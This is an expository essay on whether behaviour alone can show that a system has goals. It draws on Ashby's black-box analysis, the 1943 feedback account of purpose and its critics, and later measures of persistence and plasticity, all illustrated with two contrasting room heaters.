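# Ashby's black box and whether behaviour can show that a system has goals

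## The sealed box and the question of goals

A black box is a system that an experimenter can act on and observe from outside but cannot open. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) asked what the experimenter can find out about the contents and what must stay hidden. A similar question arises about goals. People readily say that a thermostat, a heat-seeking missile or a hunting falcon has a goal, mostly because of how it behaves. Engineers, biologists and philosophers have disagreed since the 1940s about whether behaviour is enough to establish a goal, or whether one also needs to know how the parts inside interact.

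Two room heaters show the difficulty. Suppose that the temperature of a room follows the equation

*T* = *O* + *H* + *D*

where *O* is the outdoor temperature, *H* is the number of degrees the heater adds, and *D* stands for anything else that warms or cools the room, such as a draught or a hot oven. Heater F has a thermometer in the room. It measures *T* and turns *H* up or down until *T* is 20. Heater S has its only thermometer outdoors. It measures *O* and sets *H* = 20 − *O*, and nothing that happens in the room makes any difference to it.

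Let *D* be zero. When *O* is 5, F adds 15 degrees to bring the room to 20. S also adds 15, because it subtracts 5 from 20. When *O* is 12, both add 8. Anyone who records only the settled readings will get the same log for both heaters, though only F senses the room.

Whether the difference shows earlier, while F is still adjusting toward the right setting, depends on how the heaters are built. Suppose that at each step F raises *H* by half the shortfall, 20 − *T*, and that S has a slow valve, which closes half the gap between the current *H* and 20 − *O*. With *D* at zero, *T* equals *O* + *H*, so the shortfall and the gap are equal. If the outdoor temperature drops from 12 to 5, both heaters raise *H* from 8 to 11.5 and then to 13.25, on the way to 15.

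S also produces a 20-degree room, and whoever wrote its formula presumably wanted one. This makes it hard to say that F has the goal of a 20-degree room while S merely follows a formula.

### Ashby and the black box

Ashby (1903–1972) studied zoology at Cambridge and then medicine in London, and spent three decades in psychiatric posts, according to the Science Museum Group's *Ashby, William Ross 1903*. He first pursued cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, in private. According to the British Library's *Pioneering cybernetics* (2016), he started a journal as a student in 1928, to relax, and kept it until a few months before his death, filling over 7,000 pages. In 1948 he finished the homeostat, an electrical machine that restored its own balance after a disturbance and that newspapers called a robot brain.

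The black box came from electrical engineering. Petrick's *Building the Black Box* traces how cyberneticians of the 1950s and 1960s adopted a concept that electronic engineers had already described. In Ashby's telling, an engineer gets a sealed box with some terminals where he can apply any voltage and others where he can take readings, and he has to work out what he can about the contents. This problem sometimes arose in practice, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide without opening it whether to send it back for repair or scrap it.

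Ashby thought people faced the same problem everywhere. A clinician tests a patient who has lost speech after a brain injury and tries to infer which mechanisms have failed. A child works a door handle without seeing the latch. Ashby therefore accepted the casing for the time being and asked what a persistent experimenter could discover without opening it. He answered that all such knowledge comes from re-coding the record of inputs and outputs. Re-coding can produce a table of which state follows which under each input, but it cannot yield anything the record does not already contain.

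### Inputs, feedback and equilibrium

*Behavior, purpose and teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines input and output broadly. An output is any change that the object produces in its surroundings, and an input is any outside event that modifies the object. Ashby's usage is more practical. Inputs are the places where the experimenter can force a change, and outputs are the places where he watches for one. The inputs to an electrical device are usually few and obvious, but an animal's inputs include every variable whose change directly affects it, so the experimenter has to choose some of them without being sure that the choice is good.

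Ashby defines a state as any well-defined condition that an observer could recognise if it occurred again. The heated room's state at a given moment might be the values of *T*, *O*, *H* and *D*. In a determinate machine, the present state and the input together allow only one next state.

Feedback exists between two parts when each affects the other. In the room with heater F, *T* affects *H* and *H* affects *T*. With heater S, *O* affects *H* and *H* affects *T*, but *T* does not affect *H*, so there is no feedback between them. Feedback is negative when a small displacement, followed round the loop, comes back with its sign reversed. If the room with heater F becomes a degree too warm, F lowers *H*, and the lower *H* cools the room, so the displacement shrinks.

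Ashby warned against relying too heavily on this test. Suppose that at every step two quantities, *x* and *y*, each become half the other's present value. Raising either one raises the other, so the feedback is positive, yet both shrink towards zero instead of growing without limit. Ashby also reported that practical engineers wanted to reserve the word "feedback" for cases where an actual wire or nerve carries the effect back, because the mathematicians' definition also covers the relation between the position and momentum of an ordinary pendulum. He sided with the mathematicians. Anyone who accepts their definition must either grant that pendulums have goals or require more than feedback as evidence of a goal.

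Both heaters are regulators, devices that keep some variable within limits despite disturbances. Ashby distinguished regulators that react to a threat from those that react to an error. A mouse that reaches its hole before the cat's claws arrive has reacted to the threat. A water-bath controlled by a thermostat reacts to the error, because no information about a cold flask reaches the thermostat until the flask has begun to cool the water. Heater S is like the mouse, at least in how it responds to the weather, and heater F is like the water-bath. Heylighen and Joslyn's *Buffering, feedback, feedforward* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 2001) uses room heating to make the same contrast and calls control that works from an early warning "feedforward". Neither kind is always better, because feedback can't act until some error appears, and feedforward makes mistakes whenever something happens that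 its sensors don't cover.

An equilibrium is a state that a system stays in when nothing disturbs it. It is stable if the system returns to it after a small push. A cube resting on a face and a cone balanced on its point are both in equilibrium, but only the cube returns after a five-degree tilt. A billiard ball on a level table stays wherever the push leaves it. Stability also depends on the size of the push. A pencil standing on its flat end may recover from a one-degree tilt but fall over at five degrees.

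Ashby counted goal-seeking behaviour as one example of stability around an equilibrium. He said that his homeostat "does nothing more than run to a state of equilibrium", although the route could be intricate. He also gave burning petrol as an example of stability, because a partly extinguished petrol fire flares up again, but few people would say that the fire has a goal of staying lit.

### Persistence and plasticity

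Philosophers have mostly described goal-seeking with two terms from the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, plasticity and persistence. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) calls a system plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. The system is persistent if it makes compensating changes when a disturbance within some range would otherwise prevent the outcome. Tugby's example is a falcon, which heads for its prey from any corner of a field and alters its flight when the prey moves or something gets in the way. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) defines the terms in much the same way, but by reference to a trajectory. Persistence is the tendency to return to the trajectory after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find it from many starting points.

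Because the definitions include the phrase "within some range", heater S satisfies both. It brings the room to 20 on cold days and mild ones, so it is plastic. It also compensates for a cold front that would otherwise chill the room, so it is persistent with respect to the weather. By these definitions, S differs from F only in which disturbances it can handle.

Bedau gives a harder case in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns there if nudged, so it is both plastic and persistent, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Bedau's uncontroversial case of goal-directedness is the system that holds the water content of a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent by changing how fast the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. People who call the blood system goal-directed, but not the marble, mean that the blood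 system tends towards its state *because* it is directed at that state. Most of the disagreement is over what this "because" requires.

### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest way to gather evidence is to watch without intervening. An observer might record the outdoor temperature, the heater's output and the room temperature through a winter. If only the weather disturbs the room, the records will fit F and S equally well, no matter how long the observer continues.

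Choosing the inputs is better than only watching, because it shows what depends on what, which watching often cannot do. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) describes the black box method this way: the investigator varies the inputs systematically and observes the outputs, much as a behavioural psychologist pairs stimulus with response. Ashby's everyday example is a person in a strange room who flips one switch at a time to find out which works the light. But the method can reveal only differences that appear under the inputs tried. A laboratory could put the whole house in a cold chamber and run *O* through every value up to 20, and the two heaters would behave the same way at each of them.

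An experimenter can also disturb the surroundings by pushing on whatever the system may be controlling, then leaving the system free to respond. With the heaters, this means changing *D*, for instance by opening a window, which cools the room without affecting the outdoor thermometer. The experimenter doesn't need to know what is in the box, but does need a guess about what it might be controlling.

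Or someone can open the casing and look inside. A wire from a thermometer in the room to the heater's valve would be good evidence that the room's temperature affects *H*. It would be less clear what the wire had to do with goals, because that depends on what a goal is.

In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) distinguishes how we can tell that something is goal-directed from what makes it so, a distinction that applies to all this evidence. Nagel had rejected the idea that an internal program makes a process goal-directed, arguing in part that nobody can observe the program, so people must be judging by something else. Okasha replies that this confuses the two questions. A doctor may recognise measles by the rash, but the virus is what makes it measles. So behaviour might be excellent evidence of a goal even if having a goal consists in something internal. Conversely, a goal might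 consist only in behaviour, including how the system would behave in situations that never arise, and then a short record could miss it.

### Any goal, which goal, and whose

"Does this system have a goal?" tends to run together three questions, and evidence that bears on one may be useless for another.

*Does it have any goal at all?* The marble shows that reliably ending up somewhere isn't enough to establish a goal. Failure doesn't rule one out either. Tugby borrows an example from Rosenblueth and his co-authors of a machine with badly adjusted feedback, which overshoots its target every time and never recovers. The machine still seems to have a target, and it is hard to say what distinguishes it from a machine that has none.

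*Which goal does it have?* Tugby borrows the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole when nothing comes out. The crouching fits the hypothesis that the cat is after a mouse, but also that it is after a bird. Experiments can sometimes rule out some of the possible goals. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of the day. Wright held that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, that experiments with artificial lamps can establish this, and that the benefit they get from the behaviour is a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but the lamps would still let an experimenter vary the light separately from the conditions that usually change with it. Heater F raises the same problem. It may be keeping the room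 at 20 degrees, or only keeping its thermometer at 20 degrees, and these goals require the same behaviour until a patch of sunlight falls on the thermometer.

Ashby set aside the question of where a machine's goal comes from. Throughout his book he assumed that outside considerations had already fixed the goal, such as whether a control device must keep an incubating room hot or a refrigerating room cold. Heater F's goal of 20 degrees came from a designer, or from whoever last turned the dial. *A Matter of Time* (2026) contrasts machines of this sort, whose goals an outside observer specifies in advance, with living things, whose most basic goal, to become and remain viable, comes from their own organisation. Tugby points out that on Nagel's kind of theory, a designer's intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a device to have a given goal. A device that came together by accident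 could still be goal-directed, and a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people even though its maker never intended this. Learning what the maker wanted would then give the wrong answer about the weapon's goal.

### Five views

Whether behaviour can show that a system has goals is still disputed. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) want to settle the question by experiment, whatever the system is made of and wherever it came from. They distrust philosophical commitments about which words apply to which things. Others doubt that behavioural experiments could be enough, but disagree about what is missing.

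On the behavioural view, which goes back to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, purpose is a pattern in what a system does in relation to its surroundings. Ashby held that the record can show only how a box behaves, including whether it is stable around some state, and that the choice of goal comes from outside. Defenders of a structural view, including Nagel, hold that a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised, so behaving as a goal-directed system would is not enough. On the self-maintenance view, goals belong to systems that keep themselves in existence, and *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* quotes proponents who hold that an organism's goal and its existence are the same thing. Another view is that a system has a goal when talk of goals gives the best description of its behaviour. This has something in common with *Agency, goal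 directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, which allows that such talk can be a useful shorthand for a system that physics and chemistry could in principle explain without it.

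## The view that purpose is a pattern of behaviour

Wiener, a mathematician, and Bigelow, an engineer, had spent part of the war on anti-aircraft fire, where the gunner has to predict from a plane's past movements where it will be when the shell arrives. In 1943 they and the physiologist Rosenblueth published a paper defending purpose as a scientific concept. Most scientists had dropped the concept because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. The three thought they could avoid this by treating purpose as a way of behaving in relation to one's surroundings.

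### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguished two ways of studying an object. Behavioural study is concerned with the object's output and how it relates to the input, and leaves out what is inside. "Functional" study, in their unusual sense of the word, is concerned with the object's structure and organisation, and treats its interactions with its surroundings as incidental. Animals and machines differ deeply in functional terms, such as in being made of proteins or metal, but behavioural study can put both in the same class. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, connects this with a later paper in which Rosenblueth and Wiener observed that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input. If purpose belongs to the relation between output and input, one can find out whether a thing's behaviour is purposeful without knowing what it is made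 of.

The classification first divides behaviour into active and passive. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy of its output, and otherwise passive. The flight of a thrown stone is passive, and so is the soaring of a bird, because the bird only controls energy that stays in the air around it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes active behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and otherwise as random. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has such a final condition. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement isn't directed at any particular final condition.

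Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow divided purposeful behaviour by whether it uses negative feedback, in which the object's remaining distance from its goal controls what it does next. The torpedo uses this feedback, but a snake striking at a frog does not, because the strike ends before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. They called only purposeful behaviour with feedback "teleological".

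Behaviour with feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba just follows whatever it is reacting to. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow suggested that humans might differ from other mammals partly in how many orders of prediction they can manage.

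The best example of how useful it is to describe behaviour by its goal compares a faulty machine with a brain injury. In the machine, feedback is badly adjusted, so each overshoot sets off a stronger correction the other way and the swings keep growing. A patient with a damaged cerebellum may look normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings in the same growing arcs and the water spills. Rosenblueth and his co-authors suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. They reached this hypothesis by describing the hand's movement in terms of its goal and its error, and a list of muscle contractions would hardly have led them to it.

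### Interpreted or intrinsic?

The phrase "may be interpreted" makes purpose sound like something an observer is free to see or not. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that its definition is vague, even "operationally largely meaningless". Yet it also calls the torpedo *intrinsically* purposeful and holds that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. On this account, someone who decides to drink selects the purpose, and the muscles follow automatically. An experimenter who stimulates the motor cortex sets off a movement but not a purpose. But the arm might move in the same way in both cases, so studying behaviour cannot be relied on to reveal the difference.

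Feedback raises a similar difficulty, because whether signals from the goal are steering a device seems to be a fact about how the device works. Readers still disagree about whether the paper's account depends on internal mechanism. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, class it as an early attempt to explain goals by such mechanism. Nahas insists that it defines feedback only by externally observable inputs and outputs.

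The two room heaters give Nahas's reading some support. When someone opens a window, heater F turns itself up and heater S does not. An experimenter can therefore find the feedback in F without opening the casing, though not just by watching. If purpose is a pattern of behaviour, the pattern has to include what the system would do under disturbances that may never happen.

Another problem is that the authors introduce the snake as a case without feedback shortly after writing that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas reconciles the two statements by supposing that a signal from the goal must *start* any purposeful behaviour, whereas in teleological behaviour the signals continue throughout. This explanation fits the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes, but not their other example, a machine that is set to hit a glowing object although it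 is insensitive to light. Nor does it fit heater S, which never receives a signal from the room.

### The exchange with Taylor

The philosopher Richard Taylor, then at Brown University, criticised the paper in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noted that if behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also noted that the paper does not define "correlation", and took the word to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. On that reading a great many processes reach a goal. For example, a stone that rolls downhill and stops against a wall ends up in a definite spatial relation to the wall. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

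His most damaging example was a compass needle. He had restated negative feedback as an arrangement in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose what it is doing. A compass needle fits this definition because it swings back to north when someone pushes it aside, although nobody had meant to include compass needles.

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* and conceded his point about the compass. They called the needle's behaviour passive, but thought it desirable to count its return as purposeful, with the resting position as the goal. Nahas points out that this changed the classification, because in 1943 only active behaviour could be purposeful.

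Conceding that the needle has a goal was consistent, but it makes it hard to deny one to a marble settling in a bowl. Ernst von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, thought that the needle was a misleading example and that Taylor had misunderstood feedback. The magnetic field wholly determines where the needle comes to rest, as the wind determines the direction of a weathervane. A feedback device responds to the difference between a signal and an internal reference value. This distinction is real, but a defender of the behavioural view can use it only if it also shows in the device's behaviour.

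*The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a stronger argument from Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, in which a car is following a man along a road, clearly to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were steering instead of a human being. Someone who wants to predict the next turn needs to know much the same things in both cases, such as where the man is and how quickly the steering corrects.

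Taylor's rejoinder appeared directly after the reply. He accepted that he should have offered an account of his own, and explained purposeful behaviour by the agent's desire for some outcome and belief that the behaviour will bring it about. On this account, the human driver has a purpose because he wants to hit the man, while the mechanical car has none because it has no desires, however well it steers. Taylor also observed that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had published virtually the same theory as the one he was attacking in 1917, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

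Taylor did not require that the agent be conscious of the belief. He wrote that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold, even if he had never given the chair a thought. He said something similar about desire. The best behavioural reply is that if a belief can be tacit, Taylor needs to explain what it consists in beyond a readiness to behave in certain ways. If it consists only in that, he has no clear reason to deny tacit beliefs to the mechanical car. He also seems to have accepted that people learn one another's purposes by observing behaviour, since he made an exception only for an agent's knowledge of his own. He could still appeal to Okasha's distinction between how we recognise a goal and what makes it a goal, but he would then need to explain what a tacit desire is.

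### Scheffler's missing, unreached and ambiguous goals

In 1959, Israel Scheffler objected to explaining purpose in terms of feedback. According to Lee and McShea, one of his objections was that people pursue things that don't exist. Some have searched for the Holy Grail and others for the philosopher's stone, and neither object could send a signal to correct the search. If purposeful behaviour required signals from the goal, these searches would not have been purposeful.

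An easy reply is to put the goal inside the searcher. Von Glasersfeld, drawing on William Powers's work on feedback, says that a feedback device compares what it senses with a representation of the goal state, so the goal is neither outside the device nor in the future. A knight can compare each cup he finds with his idea of the Grail. This answers Scheffler, but it makes purpose depend on something that behavioural study leaves out.

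Someone who wants to avoid that consequence can appeal to what the knight would do: he would stop if he found a cup that passed his tests and ride past any other. Tugby agrees that there are reasons to state the theory in terms of what would happen in various circumstances, but finds it hard to do so without counterexamples or circularity. For instance, the knight would stop at the Grail only if he still wanted it, and wanting it is the kind of thing the theory was supposed to explain.

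Goals that exist but are never reached are easier to handle. The cerebellar patient may never get the glass to his mouth, but his hand swings back and forth across the path to it, so anyone watching can tell where the glass was meant to go. Some failures are less informative. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, discuss a well-known mistake in infants, who keep reaching for a toy in its old hiding place after watching someone hide it in a new one. Someone who had only a log of the movements might conclude that the infant's goal was the old place. Barandiaran and Rama instead treat the mistake as a breakdown of coordination among the infant's goals and its learned links between perceiving and acting.

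Scheffler also argued that one act can fit several goals, as with the cat that crouches at an empty mousehole and might be after a mouse or a bird. The natural reply is to run more trials, releasing a mouse or a bird on the other side of the room to see which one the cat chases. That may well settle the matter for this cat, although how many goals would still fit after a long series of such trials is partly a mathematical question. The reply also means that the purpose of the crouching depends on what the cat would do in other situations, not on the crouching itself.

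### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea set the search for a definition aside and proposed to measure how goal-directed a thing is. Their measure of persistence compares its moves with chance:

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

*N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that bring the thing closer to the goal, and *R* is the probability that a random move would bring it closer. In an open channel *R* is one half. At the edge of a grid it may be higher or lower, depending on which moves the edge blocks. *P* is 1 if every move is towards the goal and 0 if the moves are no better than chance.

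Plasticity is *Q* = 1/*S*, where *S* is the slope of the best-fitting line when the experimenter plots the length of each path to the goal against the starting distance from the goal. Something that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If each extra centimetre of starting distance adds two centimetres of travel, *Q* is one half.

They first tried the measures on the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, using another team's recordings of cells in a narrow channel with a chemical attractant at one end. These bacteria swim straight, tumble into a random new direction and swim again. Their runs are longer when the concentration is rising. In one stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 half-second moves (52.3 per cent) were towards the attractant, which gives a persistence of about 0.045. Values were similar in most of the channel. Over thousands of moves, this small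 bias carries the population up the gradient.

The other subject was a person who searched a metal plate with one finger for a hidden source of heat, moving along the lines of a 17-by-9 grid. Over 40 runs, the person first noticed warmth at an average of 3.9 grid units from the source. Persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48 within four units of the source, and between 0.09 and 0.26 from four to 12 units away.

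For most of the distance those outer values cover, the searcher could not feel the source, so it was in much the same position as Scheffler's knight. Lee and McShea explain the better-than-chance scores by the searcher's habit of turning away from the edges towards places it had not yet tried. A sensible search can therefore produce persistence without any signal from the goal. This helps with Scheffler's objection, but it also means that a positive score is not evidence of feedback.

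The person's plasticity was 0.176, compared with 0.714 and 0.502 for the bacteria. Lee and McShea warn against comparing the two species because the set-ups were different. The grid also lowered the human score, because they measured starting distance in a straight line but path length in steps along the grid. A source three units across and four units up was therefore five units away but took at least seven steps to reach.

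The two bacterial figures come from two different goals, which Lee and McShea chose. They drew a finish line at a position in the channel that they call arbitrary, then repeated the calculation with a line nearer the attractant. The bacteria scored fairly well on both, although there is no reason to think that either line mattered to them. A good score therefore doesn't show that an experimenter has found the right goal. Lee and McShea accept that the user must already know where the goal is. They also say that the scores can't establish whether something is goal-directed, and they offer the measures for systems that people already agree to call goal-directed. A marble sinking to the bottom of a bowl of syrup would score close to 1 on both measures.

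The example of the two heaters suggests that the nature of the disturbance matters for persistence, although Lee and McShea write that it doesn't. Suppose it is 12 degrees outside and both rooms are at 20. If the weather turns three degrees colder, both rooms drop to 17 and both heaters bring them back, with every move towards the goal. If an open window cools the rooms by three degrees instead, F's room recovers and S's room stays at 17. Lee and McShea can reply that every score belongs to one particular environment, which they stress elsewhere. But then an experimenter who tests only changes in the weather will give both heaters the top score for persistence.

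The measures are useful even if none of this is settled. They can be used to test whether a hungry animal is more persistent than a fed one, or whether a steeper gradient makes bacteria more plastic. Persistence can be scored even when the system never reaches the goal, but plasticity can't, because it depends on the length of completed paths. By these measures, goal-directedness is a matter of degree and has at least two components that can vary separately.

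### McShea's directing fields

Measuring persistence doesn't explain it. Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, has argued since 2012 that the explanation is largely outside the goal-directed thing, in a larger "field" that surrounds and directs it. The field may be a chemical gradient around a bacterium or the sound spreading from a torpedo's target. *Field goals* (2022) adds the examples of a sunflower that follows the sun and a driverless car guided by satellite signals. The field accounts for persistence because it is still there to direct the thing back wherever it strays, and for plasticity because it reaches many starting points.

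McShea accepts that a system's internal parts matter. *Agency as Internal Control* gives the example of a dung beetle moving away from a dung pile, which it could not do without its eyes, nerves and muscles. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, argue that an explanation needs the field as well as mechanisms. The heat experiment fits this view, since the searcher's persistence rose sharply once the finger was close enough to feel the warmth. But an explanation based on feedback would have predicted the same result.

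A compass needle is a problem for McShea's account too. It sits in a literal field, returns to north after a push and finds north from any starting angle. McShea could accept the needle as a simple case of goal-directedness, as Rosenblueth and Wiener did. He already applies the concept broadly, counting an evolutionary trend as goal-directed when natural selection steers a lineage. If he rejects the needle, he needs a rule for distinguishing fields that direct from fields that merely push. The John Templeton Foundation's *Purpose agency and field theory*, a description of a research grant, acknowledges that what counts as a directing field, and how fields direct things, both need more work.

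Some recent critics object to looking outside a system to explain its goals. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) criticises field theory for modelling living things on artefacts and tracing their ends to external guidance. Nahas makes a similar complaint about the whole tradition from 1943 onwards. He argues that a machine gets its purpose from the people who make and use it, so a theory that takes the machine as its model leaves out the agent whose purpose it is. McShea can answer that a torpedo tracks its target in the same way whoever built it, and that whose goal it serves is a separate question.

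Field theory at least gives a reason for treating the two heaters differently, which is that the warmth of the room directs F and the outdoor air directs S. An experimenter would still have to open the window or look inside the casing to find this out.

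## Ashby's account of what a sealed box can reveal

An experimenter can learn something about heater F by opening a window, without touching its casing. In chapter 6 of his 1956 book, Ashby worked out how much can be learned this way. The chapter (pages 86 to 117) does not discuss purpose, and the book's index lists goals only at pages 81, 219 and 230. He had connected the two subjects in private, in *Volume 19 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1954), which continues into 1956 and has headings for goals and teleology as "cause" in a discussion of the black box. Still, readers have to infer what chapter 6 implies about goals from its results about other things.

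### From the record to the table

Suppose a box falls out of a flying saucer. The finder writes that at 11.18 he did nothing and the box hummed at 240 cycles a second. At 11.19 he pushed a switch marked K and the note rose to 480. At 11.20 he accidentally pushed a button marked "!" and the box became 20 degrees hotter. Ashby called this kind of record, of the input and output states at a series of times, a protocol. He thought that someone who knows nothing about a box may as well choose the inputs by throwing a die, because no facts yet favour a better method.

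His worked example has two inputs, α and β, and four outputs, f, g, h and j. The protocol covers 17 successive times. In the table below, each row is a spell during which the input stayed the same:

| Times | Input | Outputs, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | α | g, j, f, f, f |
| 6 to 8 | β | f, h, h |
| 9 and 10 | α | h, j |
| 11 | β | f |
| 12 | α | h |
| 13 and 14 | β | j, f |
| 15 | α | h |
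| 16 | β | j |
| 17 | α | f |

To analyse it, the experimenter takes each time in turn and notes which output comes next. Input α with output g is followed by output j, and α with j is followed by f. The combination of α and f occurs three times and is followed by f each time. Sorting all 16 transitions this way gives the following table.

| Input | From f | From g | From h | From j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
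| α | f, f, f | j | j, j, j | f, f |
| β | h, h, h | none observed | h, h | f, f |

No cell contains two different letters, so the box behaved as a determinate machine throughout the record. The experimenter can now write the letter in each cell just once. The resulting table is the box's canonical representation, which shows which state follows each state under each input.

One cell is empty because output g occurs only at the start and nothing in the table leads back to it, so the experimenter can't find out what β would do to a box at g. Ashby called such states inaccessible. One of his examples is a new type of enemy mine that explodes while someone is investigating it. An animal that learns presents the same problem, because nobody can simply put it back in its untaught state. Psychologists usually get round this by taking another animal of the same species.

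The table is a re-coding of the protocol. Ashby thought that nobody could learn more than the table contains from a box with given inputs and outputs, because the protocol is all the experimenter has. If the experimenter reports something he could not have worked out from the protocol, he got it from somewhere else, perhaps from experience with similar boxes. Ashby called this "borrowed" knowledge and did not use it. When an observation conflicted with what someone had expected of the box, Ashby accepted the observation.

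If one cell had contained both f and h, the experimenter could have tried recording more variables. A chemist whose results seem erratic may find that they become regular once he accounts for traces of chloride. Ashby thought that much research consists of searching for a set of variables that makes a system predictable. Alternatively, the experimenter could have given up on predicting each step and looked for regular averages.

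The table shows the kind of behaviour that Ashby elsewhere called goal-seeking, although the example has nothing to do with goals. If the experimenter holds the input at α, the box goes from j to f, from g or h to j and then f, and at f it stays. It therefore reaches f from every starting point and returns there after any displacement. If he switches the input to β, the box goes to h and stays there instead, much as a room settles at a new temperature when someone turns the thermostat. The record can show where the box ends up and what changes that end point, but not whether anything inside compares the present output with f.

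### Machines that no test can tell apart

Even a complete table identifies a mechanism only "up to an isomorphism", in Ashby's phrase. Two machines are isomorphic if a one-to-one renaming of the inputs and states of one turns its table into the other's. Ashby gave an example of two small isomorphic machines, M and N, that look unrelated.

| Machine M | From a | From b | From c | From d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
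| Input α | a | c | d | c |
| Input β | b | a | d | c |

| Machine N | From g | From h | From j | From k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input δ | k | j | h | g |
| Input ε | k | h | g | g |

Renaming δ as β, ε as α, and g, h, j and k as c, a, b and d turns N's table into M's. A resting state in one machine corresponds to a resting state in the other. For instance, N stays at h under ε, and M stays at a under α.

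Isomorphic machines can be physically very different. In one of Ashby's pair of examples, the experimenter turns an axle, which pulls through a spring on a heavy wheel that dips into a trough of liquid, and he reads off the wheel's angle. In the other, he sets the voltage across a circuit containing a coil, a resistor and a capacitor, and a meter adds up the current that has passed. With suitable components, both obey the equation

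*a* d²*z*/d*t*² + *b* d*z*/d*t* + *cz* = *w*

where *w* is the input and *z* the output. In the mechanical system, *a* depends on the wheel's inertia, *b* on the friction of the liquid and *c* on the stiffness of the spring. In the electrical one, the coil, the resistor and the capacitor take over these roles. If both start from rest and receive the same inputs, their outputs agree at every moment. With the middle of each machine covered up, an infinite number of tests would not distinguish them. And if the experimenter holds the input steady, each output settles at a value that depends on the input and returns there after a disturbance. If settling in this way is enough for having a goal, then both machines have one.

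The wheel and the circuit arguably have the same structure in different materials, so this example is compatible with the view that goals depend on internal structure. Ashby's other example is harder to reconcile with that view. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had shown that indefinitely many different relay networks can produce any given behaviour. Suppose that current must flow from one terminal to the other when, and only when, relays X and Y are both energised. The obvious network puts a contact worked by X in series with a contact worked by Y. But an engineer could add a side branch with two contacts in series, both worked by X, one that closes when X is energised and one that opens. No current ever flows through that branch, so the network behaves as it did before, and the engineer could add any number of such branches.

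Someone who holds the structural view can answer this too, because an idle branch contributes nothing to how the network does its job. An example in which the same behaviour can occur with or without feedback is harder to dismiss.

### Feedback that disappears

An experimenter can find feedback between the dials of a box without opening it. To test whether *x* has an immediate effect on *y*, he compares two occasions that differ only in *x* and looks at what *y* does next. Then he tests for an effect of *y* on *x* in the same way.

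Ashby illustrated how little this requires with a letter from the owner of a haunted house. Two ghostly noises, a Singing and a Laughter, are each either sounding or silent in any given minute. The Singing stays as it was unless the owner played the organ during a minute without Laughter, in which case it switches. The Laughter copies what the Singing did a minute earlier if incense was burning, and does the opposite if not. These rules imply that the noises affect each other only while the organ is playing. When it is silent, the Singing affects the Laughter but not the reverse. The owner could discover this feedback, and when it is present, just by listening, and he could also silence the noises, all without knowing what the ghosts are made of. If both noises are sounding, he should spend one minute with neither organ nor incense, then one minute playing the organ without incense, and from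 then on burn incense and leave the organ alone.

The trouble begins when someone chooses different dials. In Ashby's system A, two quantities change together at each step, and a prime marks the next value:

*x*′ = ½(*x*² + *y*²) + *xy* + *y*

*y*′ = ½(*x*² + *y*²) + *xy* + *x*

*x* and *y* affect each other. When *x* is 1, the next *x* is ½ if *y* is 0 and 3 if *y* is 1. When *y* is 0, the next *y* is 0 if *x* is 0 and 1½ if *x* is 1.

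Now suppose that the experimenter records the difference *u* = *x* − *y* and the sum *v* = *x* + *y* instead. To find the next difference, he subtracts the second equation from the first. In the answers to his exercises, Ashby explained this step with groceries: if *x* is the price of butter and *y* the price of sugar, tomorrow's difference in price is tomorrow's price of butter less tomorrow's price of sugar. The squares and the products cancel, leaving *y* − *x*, which is −*u*. Adding the equations gives *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*² + *x* + *y*, which is *v*² + *v*. System A has become system B:

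*u*′ = −*u*

*v*′ = *v* + *v*²

The next *u* depends only on *u*, and the next *v* only on *v*, so neither variable affects the other and there is no longer any feedback between them.

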